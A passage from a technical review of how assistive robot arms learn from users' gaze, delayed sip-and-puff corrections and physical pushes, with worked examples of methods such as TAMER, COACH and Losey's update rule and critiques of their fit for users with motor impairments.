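Zuo and colleagues also ran a test closer to a correction, in which the user chose a new object after the robot had started moving towards another. The written instruction stayed the same. The robot completed the new task in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 4 and 5 for two language-based systems. Redirecting a movement was evidently much harder than choosing its target beforehand.

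The user's gaze changed only the robot's immediate action. Researchers had labelled the targets in the training data by hand, and the policy did not learn from the user's later choices. The experiments compared control methods rather than groups of users, so they do not show how well the system would work for people with motor or eye-movement impairments.

### Gaze as a sign of trouble

Gaze may also be informative when the user isn't trying to communicate. For example, a worried glance may show that a correction is needed, even though the glance isn't a correction itself.

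*Gaze for Error Detection During Human-Robot Shared Manipulation* (Aronson and Admoni, 2018) describes two patterns that accompanied problems in recordings of 24 able-bodied people spearing food with a robot arm. When the arm blocked their view, people moved their heads to see past it. When the robot's elbow got in the way, they looked at the elbow, although the hand was normally the only part of the robot they looked at. Each pattern occurred at least five times.

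Aronson and Admoni propose that a robot should learn what ordinary gaze looks like during a task and treat departures from it as a sign of trouble. This could catch problems that designers had not anticipated. The robot might then reposition the joint causing the problem, or stop assisting and give the user full manual control. They had not yet built a detector. In the later *Eye Gaze for Assistive Manipulation* (2020), they suggest that the arm should keep further away from an obstacle that the user looks at more than usual. They had not tested this idea either, and they acknowledge that they had evaluated their systems only with non-disabled people.

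Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks*, trained detectors to recognize robot failures from users' gaze. They recruited 26 people aged 18 to 34 through a university and reported no motor or eye-movement impairments among them. Each participant solved four puzzles with a robot that was made to fail once per puzzle, either by freezing for 15 seconds while holding a piece or by putting a piece in the wrong place.

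The detectors distinguished freezes from normal actions with about 90% accuracy, and misplaced pieces with about 80%, using gaze from the first five seconds of a failure. But the researchers supplied the time each failure began. A robot in use would have to check continuously, and when tested this way, the best detector was only about 60% accurate.

An alarm from such a detector is very weak evidence. Suppose its 60% accuracy holds for both failures and normal moments, and that something is wrong 5% of the time. An alarm then raises the probability of a failure from 5% to only 7%. That might justify slowing the arm, which does little harm if the alarm is false, but not changing the robot's estimate of what the user wants. Even a correct alarm would not show what the user would have preferred. Because the reaction takes seconds to appear, the robot would also have to work out which movement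 caused it.

Tabatabaei and colleagues analysed the recordings afterwards, so gaze did not affect what the robot did at the time or what it learned. The robot's failures in their study were also obvious, whereas a cup carried slightly too high may bother the user without producing any unusual eye movements.

### Learning what one person's gaze means

Gaze is much easier to learn from when the user can report mistakes another way. *X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with typing rather than a robot. The user looks at one of eight words on a screen, and a webcam-based tracker estimates which one. If the estimate is wrong, the user presses backspace. The system treats a deleted word as a mistake and a word left in place as correct, and trains a neural network to predict which words the user will keep.

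It then combines this prediction with the tracker's original guess:

P(word | gaze) ∝ P(user keeps word | gaze, word) × P_tracker(word | gaze)

Suppose the tracker assigns 60% to "cup" and 40% to "cap". Based on similar past eye images, the network predicts a 30% chance that the user would keep "cup" and a 90% chance that they would keep "cap". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.18 for "cup" and 0.36 for "cap", so the system raises the probability of "cap" to 67% and types it.

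Gao and colleagues tested X2T with 12 people with an average age of 21, and reported no impairments among them. Each participant made 250 selections with X2T and 250 with a tracker that stayed fixed after calibration. The fixed tracker became less accurate over time, probably because lighting and head position changed. X2T maintained its accuracy and did better for ten of the 12 participants. The feedback was unusually accurate, since participants deleted mistakes and kept correct words in 98.6% of cases. In simulations with the recorded data, X2T outperformed the fixed tracker over a wide range of feedback errors and fell behind only when the feedback was completely random.

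X2T raised accuracy from 46.3% to 60.7% for one person who selected words through a brain implant, but software supplied the backspaces automatically, so the pilot did not test whether the person could provide them. X2T needs a signal that works independently of the interface it is correcting, such as a button or a sip-and-puff straw.

In *ASHA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) apply a similar idea to a simulated Jaco arm that flips switches and reaches for bottles. The arm first practises these tasks without a user. The system then learns to translate webcam images of the user's eyes into the movements the user wants. After each attempt, the user presses a button to report success or failure.

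ASHA waits for a success before it learns from a failed attempt, because a report of failure doesn't identify what the user wanted. Suppose the user wants the third switch, but the arm flips the second. The user reports a failure and tries again, and the arm flips the third. The system assumes the user had the same target both times, works out how the arm should have moved in each attempt, and learns from both. With simulated users, ASHA flipped the right switch 83% of the time, but only 54% when it ignored the failed attempts.

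The gains with real people were smaller. Twelve participants, with an average age of 21 and no reported impairments, made 50 attempts at each task with each interface. Success on the first try rose from 41% with a fixed interface to 52% with ASHA for the switches, and from 65% to 74% for the bottles. Participants felt slightly more in control with ASHA, but the difference in ratings was not statistically significant.

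Part of the improvement may have come from replacing poor calibration data. Both interfaces started with recordings of people watching videos of the robot, and people move their eyes differently when they are steering. In Aronson and colleagues' food-spearing study, one-second gaze patterns were enough to tell watching from steering with 83% accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that ASHA may also have adapted to changes in lighting or head position, but their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

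Participants also used their eyes to correct the arm while it was moving. Several looked well past the target when the arm went the wrong way, and one described this as "exaggerate movement when it was wrong". A system that takes the point of gaze as the target would then aim for the wrong place. ASHA can learn to interpret these looks because it also uses the arm's position to translate gaze.

In both X2T and ASHA, gaze determines the immediate action, and separate feedback changes how the system later interprets gaze. Neither system learns the objective weights θ. After enough practice, ASHA might reliably recognise that a user wants the cup on the table, but it would not learn that they want it carried low.

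After five failed attempts at a task, ASHA discards the data and moves on to another task, because it cannot infer the user's goal without a success. This happened in 6% of bottle tasks and 20% of switch tasks across all the interfaces Chen and colleagues tested. It could matter for users with impairments, because the people whose gaze is hardest to interpret would contribute the least training data.

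## Matching a delayed correction to the robot action it answers

A robot can recognise a command correctly and still learn the wrong thing if it matches the command to the wrong moment. By the time the robot detects a breath command, the arm has moved on from whatever the user objected to.

### Where the time goes

The delay has five parts. The user notices a problem, decides what to do, switches to a control mode that can fix it, and activates the interface by pushing a stick or breathing into a straw. The device then processes the signal. Suppose these steps take 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 seconds, or 1.5 seconds in total. An arm moving at 10 cm per second travels 15 cm in that time, and a Jaco at top speed travels 30 cm. If the robot matches the correction to the arm's position when the signal arrives, it marks the wrong part of the path as the mistake.

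Mode switching is the least predictable part of the delay, because the arm may already be in the right mode. On Schweitzer and Campeau-Lecours's scrolling display, the average wait for the right mode is 3.5 seconds if each of seven modes stays lit for one second. Switching with hard breaths avoids the scrolling. In a cup-fetching task run by Nejati Javaremi and colleagues, two people with spinal cord injuries changed mode every 3.4 to 4.2 seconds without assistance. Those intervals include arm movement, so a single switch must usually have been quicker.

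Mode switches also give the robot timing information. If a correction takes three switches, the delay in the example grows from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, but the first switch registers after about 1.3 seconds. A robot that counts back from the first switch therefore has a shorter delay to account for. A scrolling display gives no such early signal, because the user waits without breathing into the straw.

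A user who needs to correct the arm in two directions may do so one direction at a time. Williams and Kirsch (2015), in *Evaluation of head orientation and neck muscle EMG signals*, had eight people steer an arm with head movements, neck and face muscles, or a joystick. All three interfaces allowed movement in three dimensions at once, but people typically moved in one dimension at a time. If a user lowers the cup and then levels it, both inputs may correct the same fault, with the second delayed only because the user was making the first.

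Device processing is the easiest part of the delay to account for, since designers can measure and subtract it. In *Efficient Self-Attention Model for Speech Recognition-Based Assistive Robots Control*, the software waited for half a second of silence, then took 75 milliseconds to process a spoken command. The brain implant in *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch scan spelling* took a median of 1.23 seconds to turn an attempted grasp into a click when its classifier needed ten votes to register a click. Requiring fewer votes should make the device faster, but it can also cause more false clicks. When the researchers lowered the threshold from seven votes to four in a spelling task, false clicks rose from about 1.7 to 6 per hour, although the difference was not statistically significant.

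### Measured response times

Response times for joystick, head array and sip-and-puff users are hard to find. Gopinath and colleagues timed responses to prompts on all three devices in a pilot study, but present the results as a graph. The times differed between devices mainly because of their control schemes, so much of the delay probably comes from working out which input to give. A faster device might not help much if the user still has to control one movement at a time.

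*Performance Analysis of a Head and Eye Motion-Based Control Interface* reports how long people took to activate on-screen buttons that control a robot. Able-bodied participants took 1.53 seconds on average with a head-motion sensor and 1.67 seconds with an eye tracker. One participant with tetraplegia took 2.58 seconds with the head sensor and 1.90 with the eye tracker. An arm travelling at 10 cm per second would move about 10 cm in the difference between the two head-sensor times. One person can't establish what is typical for people with tetraplegia, but the result shows how inaccurate a delay estimated from able-bodied users could be. The times also exclude how long it takes to notice that a robot has done something wrong.

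### Spreading the blame over recent actions

The best-known way to handle late feedback is TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed for people who train a software agent by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. TAMER divides the agent's recent behaviour into time steps. It assumes that each key press refers to one of them, and gives each step credit equal to the probability that it was the one:

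credit = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

f is the probability density of the trainer's delay, and the step began b seconds before the key press and ended a seconds before it. The credits add up to 1. Knox and Stone always set f to zero for delays below 0.2 seconds, because people can't react faster than that.

Suppose an arm carrying a cup at 10 cm per second moves level, then rises for a second, then descends for a second. The user disliked the rise, but their sip registers just as the descent ends. The robot treats the sip as a score of −1 for whatever motion the user was objecting to. The table shows how it would divide that score among the motions for two users, one whose delays are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds and another whose delays are spread evenly between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds.

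| Seconds before the sip | Distance back | Arm's movement | Credit, short-delay user | Credit, long-delay user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.5 | 0–5 cm | Descending | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5–1 | 5–10 cm | Descending | 50% | 14% |
| 1–1.5 | 10–15 cm | Rising | 0% | 36% |
| 1.5–2 | 15–20 cm | Rising | 0% | 36% |
| 2–2.5 | 20–25 cm | Level | 0% | 14% |

If the sip came from the long-delay user, the robot correctly attributes 71% of the correction to the rise (the table's figures are rounded). If it uses the short-delay user's distribution instead, it attributes the whole correction to the descent and learns to avoid the movement the user wanted.

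TAMER learns by predicting the trainer's score from features of the agent's behaviour. It averages the features of the recent steps, weighted by credit, and compares its prediction with the score it received:

error = score − w · Σ(credit × features)

w ← w + α × error × Σ(credit × features)

The vector w contains one weight per feature, and α sets the size of each change. If all the weights start at zero and α is 0.1, the sip lowers the weight on rising by 0.071 and the weight on descending by 0.014. With the wrong distribution, the weight on descending falls by 0.1 and the weight on rising stays at zero.

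Knox and Stone tested this form of TAMER with 19 people who trained a simulated car to climb a hill. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action, so TAMER spread each piece of feedback evenly over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. Over the first five attempts, these cars did better on average than cars that learned without a trainer. The trainers used two keys and never had to change mode, so these delays are a poor guide for someone using a sip-and-puff straw.

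Researchers have nevertheless reused such settings for other interfaces. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) applied an example distribution from the original TAMER paper to spoken feedback. That distribution gives only about 3 to 5% of the credit to anything that happened more than 1.5 seconds earlier, so little of it would go to the action the long-delay user was objecting to. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey of these methods, describes the best choice of distribution as unclear and largely unexplored.

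Users who know that their corrections arrive late may start giving them early, a problem that no distribution of past delays can solve. Someone who sees the arm heading for a shelf might sip before the arm has done anything wrong, and TAMER would then attribute the correction to an earlier movement that was fine.

### Eligibility traces

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, introduced COACH, which adjusts the robot's policy directly instead of predicting scores. COACH first shifts the feedback back by a fixed number of steps, d. It then spreads the feedback over earlier actions with an eligibility trace, e, a running record of recent actions that fades by a factor λ at each step:

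e ← λ × e + ∇ log π(a at step t − d | s at step t − d)

policy parameters ← policy parameters + α × feedback × e

The policy π gives the probability of choosing action a in situation s, and changing the policy's parameters in the direction ∇ log π makes that action more likely. Positive feedback makes the actions in the trace more likely, and negative feedback makes them less likely.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set d to 6, a shift of about 0.2 seconds, and used a λ of 0.95 for ordinary feedback. An action 1.5 seconds before the feedback then has 13% as much influence as one 0.2 seconds before it. A user with a typical delay of 1.5 seconds would need a d of about 45. A slower-fading trace would give earlier actions more weight, but the most recent actions would still count most.

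For especially strong praise, the researchers set λ to 0.9999, so the credit given to a past action took almost four minutes to fall by half. The robot learned each of its five behaviours in under two minutes, so this praise credited nearly everything it had done. That may suit a user who is happy with the whole task, but it would be far too broad for a complaint about one tilt of the cup. One of the researchers did all the training with a handheld game controller, so the test does not show how well COACH works with slow or irregular feedback.

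In a separate experiment, people recruited online trained a virtual dog and scored its steps from −50 to 50. They gave the same mediocre step an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, but −18.3 if it had already been mediocre. They judged the step against what they had come to expect, and a user might similarly accept a cup 30 cm above the table while the arm is still learning, then correct the same height a week later.

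Old corrections need a record of how the robot was behaving at the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapts COACH to neural networks. Its algorithm stores the probability the policy gave each action when the robot took it. This lets the system account for later changes in the policy, but not for changes in the user's standards.

Timing errors may average out over hundreds of corrections, but a user who tires easily may give only a few. In the simulated maze tests of *DQN-TAMER* (2018), every learning method did worse when feedback was less frequent.

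### What a takeover teaches an imitation policy

Many newer robots learn by imitation. A neural network receives recorded situations and learns to reproduce the actions that went with them. When a person takes over from the robot, the recording gains new examples, and the designers have to decide how much each one should count. The usual training objective is to minimise

−Σ weight × log π(recorded action | situation)

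An example with a weight of zero has no effect, and one with a weight of 2 counts as much as two ordinary examples.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, divide the recording into demonstrations, the robot's own actions, the stretch just before a takeover, and the takeover itself. They discard the stretch before the takeover, on the assumption that the robot was already going wrong. They also raise the takeovers to half of the training data. The weight for each category is its intended share divided by its actual share, as in this invented recording:

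| Part of the recording | Actual share | Intended share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Robot acting alone | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Just before a takeover | 6% | 0% | 0 |
| During a takeover | 4% | 50% | 12.5 |

Once the user lets go, the robot's actions count as its own again, with a weight of 0.5. This treats uncorrected motion as acceptable.

If the system discards the half-second before each takeover but a slow user takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the first second of the fault stays in the training data. If the arm was moving at 10 cm per second, it learns to repeat 10 cm of movement that the user was trying to stop. Discarding a longer stretch would fix this, but would also remove good examples from faster users.

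The takeover may also contain bad examples. Suppose a sip-and-puff user spends two seconds changing mode while the arm waits, and then lowers the cup for one second. If the system records ten examples per second, 20 of the 30 show the arm standing still. Each of them counts 25 times as much as an ordinary robot action, so the arm could learn to hesitate wherever the user once had to change mode. A system for these users should leave the mode changes out of the imitation data, but keep a record of their timing to help work out when the problem began.

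A robot can also learn from the fact that the user intervened, without copying what they did. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applies a penalty at the start of each takeover and uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that avoids the penalty. This could help a user who can tell that something is wrong but can't easily demonstrate the right movement. Reinforcement learning also attributes some of the penalty to earlier actions, but it still has to determine which of them caused it.

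More recent work applies takeovers to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) trained one with a method called RECAP. A second network estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task, and the system uses these estimates to label each action as better or worse than expected. The model trains on both good and bad actions, with the label as an extra input, and is then given the "better" label to make it produce better actions. Because the labels are based on the robot's progress, the system can find a bad action without knowing how long the user took to react.

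However, this only works for faults that affect progress. A cup carried too high still reaches the table, so the second network may not detect the fault. RECAP also labels every human correction as good, which is reasonable for skilled operators but risky when the straw used to control the arm may have misread the user's breath.

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes the takeover by having the operator first steer the robot back to a familiar situation and then show it how to continue. The correction then starts from a more useful place, but backing up with a sip-and-puff straw would take many extra breaths. An assistive arm could retrace its own path instead, as long as the way back is clear and reversing won't spill a drink.

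### Reducing the uncertainty

The most direct remedy is to measure each user's delay. *The Interface Usage Skills Test* (Nejati Javaremi, Sinaga et al., 2022) describes an app that shows arrows on a screen for the user to match with commands. For each arrow, the app records when the command first comes within 5 degrees of the correct direction, and it averages these times to get the response delay. It also records the settling time, after which the command stays within that range. A settling time much longer than the response delay could mean that a user with a tremor starts quickly but needs longer to give a steady command.

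By default, each arrow stays on the screen for one to two seconds. A user who responds in 0.8 seconds half the time and 2.5 seconds the other half would miss half the arrows, and their successful responses would average 0.8 seconds. Testers can lengthen the display time, and should for anyone who misses many arrows. The test is also designed for wheelchairs and tells users what to do, so it doesn't measure how long they take to notice a fault in an arm's movement.

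A closer test would have the arm make deliberate mistakes with an empty cup and time the user's corrections. For the long-delay user in the earlier example, 20 such trials would give the average delay to within about 0.1 seconds, or 1 cm of arm movement. But individual delays would still range from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, so any one correction might refer to any point along 14 cm of path. The robot therefore needs to store the whole distribution of delays, with separate ones for corrections that did and didn't need a mode change. It also needs to update these distributions because, as Nejati Javaremi and Argall note, pain and fatigue can change how much help a person needs during the day.

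Halving the arm's speed to 5 cm per second also halves the remaining uncertainty, from 14 cm to 7 cm, but a 60 cm movement then takes 12 seconds instead of six. The arm could slow down only where mistakes are likely, or when the user seems to be struggling. In Nejati Javaremi and Argall's study, people with spinal cord injuries gave commands more frequently on tasks they found harder, but the correlation was only 0.42, so an arm that used command frequency as a sign of struggling would sometimes slow down unnecessarily.

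Pausing at the first mode switch takes less time. In the example with three switches, the arm would stop after about 13 cm instead of 25 cm, and the user could finish the correction without chasing a moving cup. Letting the arm move only while the user holds down a switch is even simpler, but some people can't use this method. In *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots* (2023), one participant's head array did not allow pressing and holding.

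The robot can also finish the movement and then ask which part was wrong. This avoids time pressure, but it takes more effort from the user and relies on their memory. Asking is worthwhile only when the possible answers would teach the robot different things. If the cup was too high for the whole movement, the robot would learn the same thing whichever likely moment the user meant, so the exact delay hardly matters. If the arm rose and then descended, the robot could replay both movements and let the user choose one with a single sip or puff.

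## Turning a push on the arm into a change in its objective

Once the robot has matched a correction to a movement, it must calculate how far to change its objective weights, θ. The best-known method assumes that the person physically pushes the arm. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, and Losey and colleagues later extended it to handle pushes that change more than the person intended. Many users of assistive arms can't push one, but a joystick or a straw could provide input for the same calculation, so its assumptions about the person matter.

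### Reward and effort

The method assumes that the person judges the robot's motion by adding up the task's features, each multiplied by its weight, and subtracting a cost for effort:

reward = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ is the list of feature values at one moment, each of which the designer scales to lie between 0 and 1. The person's push is u, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for pushing. Pushing twice as hard quadruples the penalty. Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals along a whole path ξ, and the path's task reward is θ · Φ(ξ).

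Ideally, the robot would keep a probability for every possible θ, treat each push as evidence, and plan for everything the person might do next. Losey and colleagues formulate this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when something important is hidden. They use the Boltzmann-rational model of the person, in which the probability of a push rises exponentially with the reward it leads to. Solving this for a seven-joint arm takes far too long to be useful during a push, so they simplify the problem.

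One simplification is to have the robot plan as if it will know θ, which represents what the person wants, at the next moment. The robot then never moves just to learn θ, and the person has to start every correction. A second simplification replaces the probabilities over θ with a single best estimate. This makes the calculation fast, but the estimate doesn't record how certain the robot is.

### From a push to an intended path

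A push happens at one moment, while the reward depends on the whole path. Losey and colleagues therefore estimate the path the person would have preferred by bending the planned path in the direction of the push:

ξ_intended = ξ_planned + μA⁻¹U

U contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros everywhere else. The number μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the bend to neighbouring points while keeping the start and end fixed.

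In Losey and colleagues' experiments, A penalises changes in velocity, which makes the bend roughly tent-shaped. If a push halfway along the path lowers the cup by 10 cm, the intended path is also 5 cm lower at the quarter and three-quarter points. Bajcsy and colleagues used a version based on acceleration, which gives a smoother curve.

This step assumes that the person wants a gradual change that fades out in both directions. Someone who lowers the cup only to clear a shelf wants a short dip, so the robot will overestimate how much they want the cup kept low. Late pushes also count for less, because the bend has to return to zero by the end of the path. With the tent shape, a push nine-tenths of the way along changes the path's total height by only 36% as much as an equally hard push at the midpoint. A user who is slow to reach the arm therefore teaches it less for the same effort.

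### The update rule

The robot now needs to know how likely this intended path would be for each possible θ. Losey and colleagues assume that the person chooses a path with a high reward that stays close to the planned one:

P(ξ_intended | ξ_planned, θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_intended) − λ‖ξ_intended − ξ_planned‖²)

Distance from the planned path stands in for effort, since a bigger bend takes more force. To get an actual probability, the robot would have to divide by the total over every path the person could have wanted. Losey and colleagues approximate that total by looking only at paths near the planned one, which the robot believes is the best available. The probability then depends on the difference between the two paths:

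P ≈ exp(θ · [Φ(ξ_intended) − Φ(ξ_planned)] − λ‖ξ_intended − ξ_planned‖²)

This is reasonable if the robot is already nearly right and the person is only adjusting its plan.

Two more assumptions complete the derivation. One is that, for a given θ, each push is independent of the others, even if the person is only finishing what an earlier push began. The other is that θ probably lies near its starting value, with a bell-shaped prior whose variance is α. The best estimate of θ is then the one that maximises

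θ · (sum of feature changes so far) − ‖θ − θ_start‖² / 2α

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the update:

θ_new = θ + α(Φ(ξ_intended) − Φ(ξ_planned))

If the intended path has more of some feature than the planned path, that feature's weight goes up. The learning rate α is the variance of the prior, so a robot with a less certain starting estimate learns faster. The update has no effort term because that term does not contain θ.

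The robot replans its path with the new weights and continues the task. It repeats the update at every time step while the person is pushing, so a long push counts as many corrections. When nobody pushes, the intended and planned paths are identical, so the weights stay the same. If pushing is tiring, however, it is unclear whether not pushing means the person accepts the path.

The simplifications made performance only slightly worse in a small simulated task. Losey and colleagues compared the update with a slower method that keeps probabilities over θ. Regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, was 0.62 with the update and 0.55 with the slower method on a normalised scale. In another simulation, the robot learned to keep a cup away from a laptop after four corrections, while a robot that bent its path without changing θ needed more.

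### Learning from the part of the push that was a mistake

Suppose the user with the coffee is able to reach the arm and pushes the cup down, which also turns the gripper slightly. On the intended path, closeness to the table is 0.4 higher than planned, as the user wanted, but tilt is also 0.1 higher, which the user did not want.

With α set to 0.5, the update raises the weight on closeness by 0.2 and the weight on tilt by 0.05. The robot will carry the cup lower, but it has also wrongly learned that the user likes it tipped. Four such pushes would raise the weight on tilt by 0.2, as much as one push raises the weight on closeness. The user then has to push the arm more times to undo the error.

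To solve this, Losey and colleagues assume that the person means to change only one feature at any moment. The robot could work out how changing each weight in turn would alter its best path, then pick the weight whose effect best matches the push. That is too slow to do during a push, so they also assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, the weight on closeness still rises by 0.2, and the weight on tilt stays the same.

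The one-at-a-time rule depends on how the designer scales the features. If the tilt scale were five times as sensitive, the same slip would register as 0.5, and the robot would update only the weight on tilt.

Losey and colleagues simulated a person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body while trying to lower it. This person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps with the full rule and 3.56 with the one-at-a-time rule. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two rules did equally well.

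### Two studies with a Jaco arm

Losey and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint Jaco arm with two groups of people from the University of California, Berkeley. They reported no motor impairments in either group.

The first study, which Bajcsy and colleagues had also reported, compared the learning robot with one that gave way when pushed and then returned to its original path. Ten people aged 18 to 34, all with technical backgrounds, corrected the arm as it carried a cup. Their three tasks were to keep the cup upright, bring it closer to the table, and keep it away from a laptop. Each movement took 15 seconds, and participants did each task twice with each robot.

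With the learning robot, participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm stayed closer to the desired behaviour. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. They also found it much less work to correct, but not more predictable (4.7 against 4.9). One participant said that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly.

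The robot had only one weight to learn in each of these tasks, so the study could not show unintended learning. In the second study, the robot had weights for both height and tilt. Twelve people aged 18 to 30 compared the full rule with the one-at-a-time rule. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and tilt wrong |
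|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and correct weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Final error in tilt | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Final error in height | Full rule better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
| Time and force spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

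Participants also felt that they had to undo less with the one-at-a-time robot. But they knew which rule the robot was using, which may have influenced their ratings and how they pushed.

The one-at-a-time rule reduced unwanted changes to the tilt weight when only the height was wrong, but the robot learned the height less well. This is probably because tilt sometimes changed more than height during a push, so the rule discarded the information about height. The rule also didn't reduce the time or force participants needed, which matters for people who tire easily.

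Both studies made the teaching problem easier than it would be at home. The researchers chose the correct behaviour, showed it to participants beforehand, and gave the robot every feature it needed. A real user may not have a precise path in mind, and may push the arm because of something the robot has no feature for.

### Treating the push as an error in the path

Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, describe a variant that changes the path directly, without estimating a reward and replanning. The designer describes the path with a few parameters, such as the centre and radius of a stirring motion. The robot assumes that the person pushes in proportion to the gap between the path they want and the path the robot is following:

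change in parameters = α × (effect of each parameter on the desired position) × push

If a larger radius would move the hand outward at that moment, an outward push increases the radius. The robot can also use the gap in speed to interpret a push as "faster", not only "further out". Each update took 0.022 milliseconds in a simulated task, compared with 86 milliseconds for replanning.

Losey and O'Malley tested their method on simulated users who didn't behave as the robot expected. One user reacted to the arm's actual position, even when it differed from the position the robot had planned. The learning robot's total cost, which combines path errors with the robot's effort, was 24% of the cost with a robot that didn't learn, compared with 15% for a user who behaved exactly as expected. The method did worse when the user also wanted the arm to keep away from their body and the robot had no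 parameter for that preference. When the preference was strong enough, a robot that didn't learn did better.

They then had 12 people from Rice University, aged 19 to 31, correct the OpenWrist, a three-joint robot. The participants again reported no impairments. The robot had unnecessary parameters, so an imprecise push could teach it something wrong. When the path was wrong, participants spent less time correcting the learning robot than either of two alternatives, and it moved more smoothly. Results were mixed when the path was right but the timing was wrong, and participants found the speed hard to change.

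This is good evidence that the method tolerates the ordinary imprecision of an able-bodied hand, but much weaker evidence that it tolerates a user's errors when they all go in the same direction. If spasticity pulls every push towards the user's body, the robot will treat the pull as a correction to its path and keep moving closer to the user.

### Learning without a fixed list of features

Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, replace the weighted features with a neural network that scores each state of the robot. They turn every kind of input into a comparison between two paths. The network's total score for a path is R, and the probability that the person prefers path x to path y is

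P(x better than y) = exp(R(x)) / (exp(R(x)) + exp(R(y)))

Training adjusts the network to make the person's comparisons as probable as possible. A ranking compares paths the robot has already performed. A demonstration should score higher than slightly altered copies of itself. A correction should score higher than both the part of the robot's path it replaced and altered copies of itself.

Comparing a correction with altered copies of it assumes that the person got the movement nearly right. A tired user who wants the cup 20 cm lower may stop after 5 cm. An altered copy that goes a little lower would then suit the user better, but the network learns to give it a worse score. Keeping only the comparison with the robot's original path would be safer for such users.

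In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) assume only that a correction is better than what the robot was about to do. They tested the idea on 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparing corrected with planned motion worked particularly well for inferring the person's goal. They also compared moments before the correction, assuming that the motion was getting worse as the person prepared to intervene. This worked well for predicting when people would correct the robot. But for a user with a long delay, the motion may already have started to improve by the time the correction arrives.

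Mehta and Losey tested their system with 15 people from their campus, with an average age of 25, and reported no impairments among them. Each participant taught a Franka arm one of three tasks (carrying a cup near the table, keeping away from the user, or scooping and pouring) by giving two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. Their system outperformed all three alternative methods at learning to keep away from the user, and two of the three on the other tasks.

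In separate tests with simulated people and a real arm, a method with the same kind of weighted-feature update matched or outperformed the network when it had all the relevant features. The network did better on two of three tasks when the method lacked one feature, and on all three when it had none.

Rankings are the most promising part of this system for someone with no arm movement, because choosing between two paths takes one press of a switch. The demonstrations are much less accessible because participants guided the arm by hand through the whole task, which takes more strength and control than a single corrective push.

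### Pushing with a weak or spastic arm

None of these studies of physical correction reports a participant with a motor impairment, and many likely users could not take part in one. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) describes interviews and home visits in which most participants had only one or two independent movements they could use to control a robot arm. The researchers then built a system that people steer with head movements, and ran sessions with 24 people who had a range of motor impairments or related disabilities. The system shared control with the user, which is a different problem from learning from a push.

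For people who can move their arms a little, the robot could come to a position that suits them. *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments* (2025) tests a robot that chooses where to meet a person according to which joints they can move. Participants whose wrists were physically blocked reported less physical demand and effort with this approach than with simpler methods, though a blocked wrist doesn't reproduce weakness or spasticity. An assistive arm could pass within the user's reach when it is unsure of their preference.

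Some users can apply force in only one direction. A person who can bend an elbow but can't control their triceps may be able to pull the arm closer but not push it away. The method relies on people to undo unintended learning, but if the robot learns to come too close, this person can't correct it by pushing.

Force is also a poor guide to how much a weak user cares. Suppose lowering the cup by d centimetres is worth w × d to the user, and the effort of pushing it that far costs λd². The user gains most by pushing until

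d = w / 2λ

Two users who care equally about a low cup might both have w equal to 8. If λ is 0.4 for the first and 1.6 for the second, the first will lower the cup by 10 cm and the second by 2.5 cm. Losey and colleagues' update changes the weight four times as much for the first user, who is stronger, as if that person cared four times as much.

The robot could correct for this if it knew λ, because the same equation gives w = 2λd. The Boltzmann-rational model gives the same answer when it uses the exact total over all possible pushes. Losey and colleagues approximate that total, which removes λ from the update. The approximation does little harm if everyone finds pushing about equally easy, but otherwise it creates a bias against people who find it harder.

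A simpler fix is to measure each user's comfortable pushing force and scale μ to match. But this would also magnify the effect of a spasm, so the robot should cap the force it learns from at the user's deliberate maximum, or learn only from the direction of the push. According to *Interface-Aware Robotic Assistance* (2024), researchers in other fields have studied the gap between intended and actual movement extensively, but roboticists have paid it little attention.

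The one-at-a-time rule can also fail for these users. In the examples below, α is again 0.5, and each pair of numbers lists closeness to the table, then tilt.

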